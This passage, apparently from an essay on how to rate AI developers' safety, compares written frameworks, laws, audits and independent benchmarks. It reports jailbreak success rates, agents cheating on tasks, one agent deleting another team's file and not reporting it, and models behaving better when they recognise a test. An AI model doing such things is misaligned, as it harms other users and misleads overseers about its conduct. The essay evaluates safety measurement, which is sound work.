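This works only for promises that are specific enough to break. The draft's thresholds allowed such a comparison, but the final framework doesn't. xAI's vague sentence about its security, which SaferAI scored at zero, would also be very difficult to disprove. Giving low marks to such statements is a good reason to prefer SaferAI's criteria to a simple count of documents. But somebody also has to check later whether the company kept its promises and publish the result next to the score, and SaferAI's totals don't include such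 a check.

A company can also keep its promise and still contribute to harm, which a rater who checked only for compliance would miss. Anthropic's limits on military work rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but not help with choosing targets. Reports linked its technology to a strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 girls. Krishan writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the system had been used, but that even such a use wouldn't break the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering for the Index, objected that Anthropic had set limits on uses and not outcomes.

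Under California's SB 53, developers can be fined for breaking their promises, so a clear promise is now better evidence than it was when the only consequence of breaking it was embarrassment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such fines may bring developers' practice closer to their commitments over time.

California's law would do little about a case like xAI's. Grok 4 came out before the law passed, and a company could still lawfully remove an awkward threshold from its framework before the next release. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company that can afford to train leading models, and the state can enforce little if the framework is vague.

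Audits would answer the charge more directly, because an auditor can check whether a company did what it said in writing. The Future of Life Institute points to an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires independent audits. The institute's panel warned that such laws will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously and don't let them become box-ticking exercises.

### Do benchmarks and incidents measure conduct?

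FLI's current harms domain is another answer to the charge, because it uses benchmarks and incidents to judge what happens when people use the models. If the ratings mostly rewarded paperwork, a company's framework grade should be a poor predictor of its current harms grade.

| Company | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Current harms, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
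| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai (no framework) | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud (no framework) | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek (no framework) | F | D- |
| Mistral (no framework) | F | F |

Among the five companies with a framework, none got a worse grade for current harms than a company with a weaker framework. This is some evidence that the frameworks reflect conduct, but five companies is a very small sample, and some reviewers may have graded both domains and let one impression influence the other. A company can also have a middling record on current harms without a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba published none and still did better than Meta and xAI, although Chinese law may be part of the reason.

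Benchmarks measure a model's behaviour, which partly reflects the company's conduct, because the company decides how to train the model and when it is good enough to release. But a benchmark can't show whether the company would delay a dangerous model, and a developer can train a model to do well on a known test. Good scores also don't rule out serious harm, as the lawsuits against OpenAI suggest.

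Incidents are more direct evidence of conduct, especially when a company ignores warnings or responds badly. Reviewers gave Alibaba some credit because they thought it had dealt properly with an AI agent that acted without permission. But counting incidents favours companies with few users, since a popular chatbot will be involved in more tragedies than an obscure one built with the same care. Lawsuits are also only allegations until a court decides them. And incidents come too late for the risks that frameworks mainly address. A company that has never contributed to a biological attack may have excellent safeguards or may just have been lucky.

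The current harms domain is therefore good evidence that the Index grades more than paperwork, but it is a weak check on whether a company's promises about catastrophic risks can be relied on.

### Testing the models instead

Raters could also ignore the documents and test the models themselves. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2 December 2026) reported large differences between leading models on a new tracker, with the worst results for models that anyone can download. The tracker appears to be the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm Gray Swan had launched a day earlier. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

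For chemical and biological weapons, Gray Swan measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones, and against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% and 6.2% of the time. Another benchmark uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store, but deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

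A well-written policy can't improve these results. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data, which makes its benchmarks harder to game than published ones. But outsiders can't inspect the questions, so they have to trust Gray Swan. That matters because one of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model has the lowest cheating rate.

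Direct tests can also cover companies that SaferAI doesn't score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework and hadn't done so when SaferAI's paper came out. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, tested 15 downloadable models on 735 dangerous requests taken from real conversations. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of runs, the worst result. The figure rose to 68.3% with five tries at each request. In 29.5% of cases, the models refused only after they had started to act.

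But one company's models can score very differently. Gray Swan tested two Google DeepMind models in the same month and found that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal gives 62.8% for the company's older Gemini 3.8 Flash. A rater who wanted one number for Google DeepMind would have to decide which model counts.

Different tests can also make the same companies look alike or far apart. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way to make a model help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The Index puts Google DeepMind well above xAI, but this result does not show that gap. FAR.AI adds that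 withstanding its attacks is "not a certificate of safety".

Refusals can also be hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test by SaferAI in which Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark. Those refusals are reassuring about the safeguards, but they keep outsiders from measuring what the model could do if somebody got past them.

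A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limits of its own assessment, and the problem applies at least as much to outside testers, who know less about the model. The same report covers unreleased models and how the company monitors internal use and protects model weights. Outside testers with access only to released products can't examine any of these, so for now most of the evidence is the company's own account.

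Testing is most useful when the results can be compared with a written promise. Critics caught the problem with Grok 4 by comparing its hacking score with xAI's own threshold. Safeguards could be checked the same way. If OpenAI had promised that 99% of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons would fail, Gray Swan's finding that 1.4% succeeded would show that GPT-6.2 Astra had narrowly missed the target. Companies would first have to publish such targets, which SaferAI already asks them to do.
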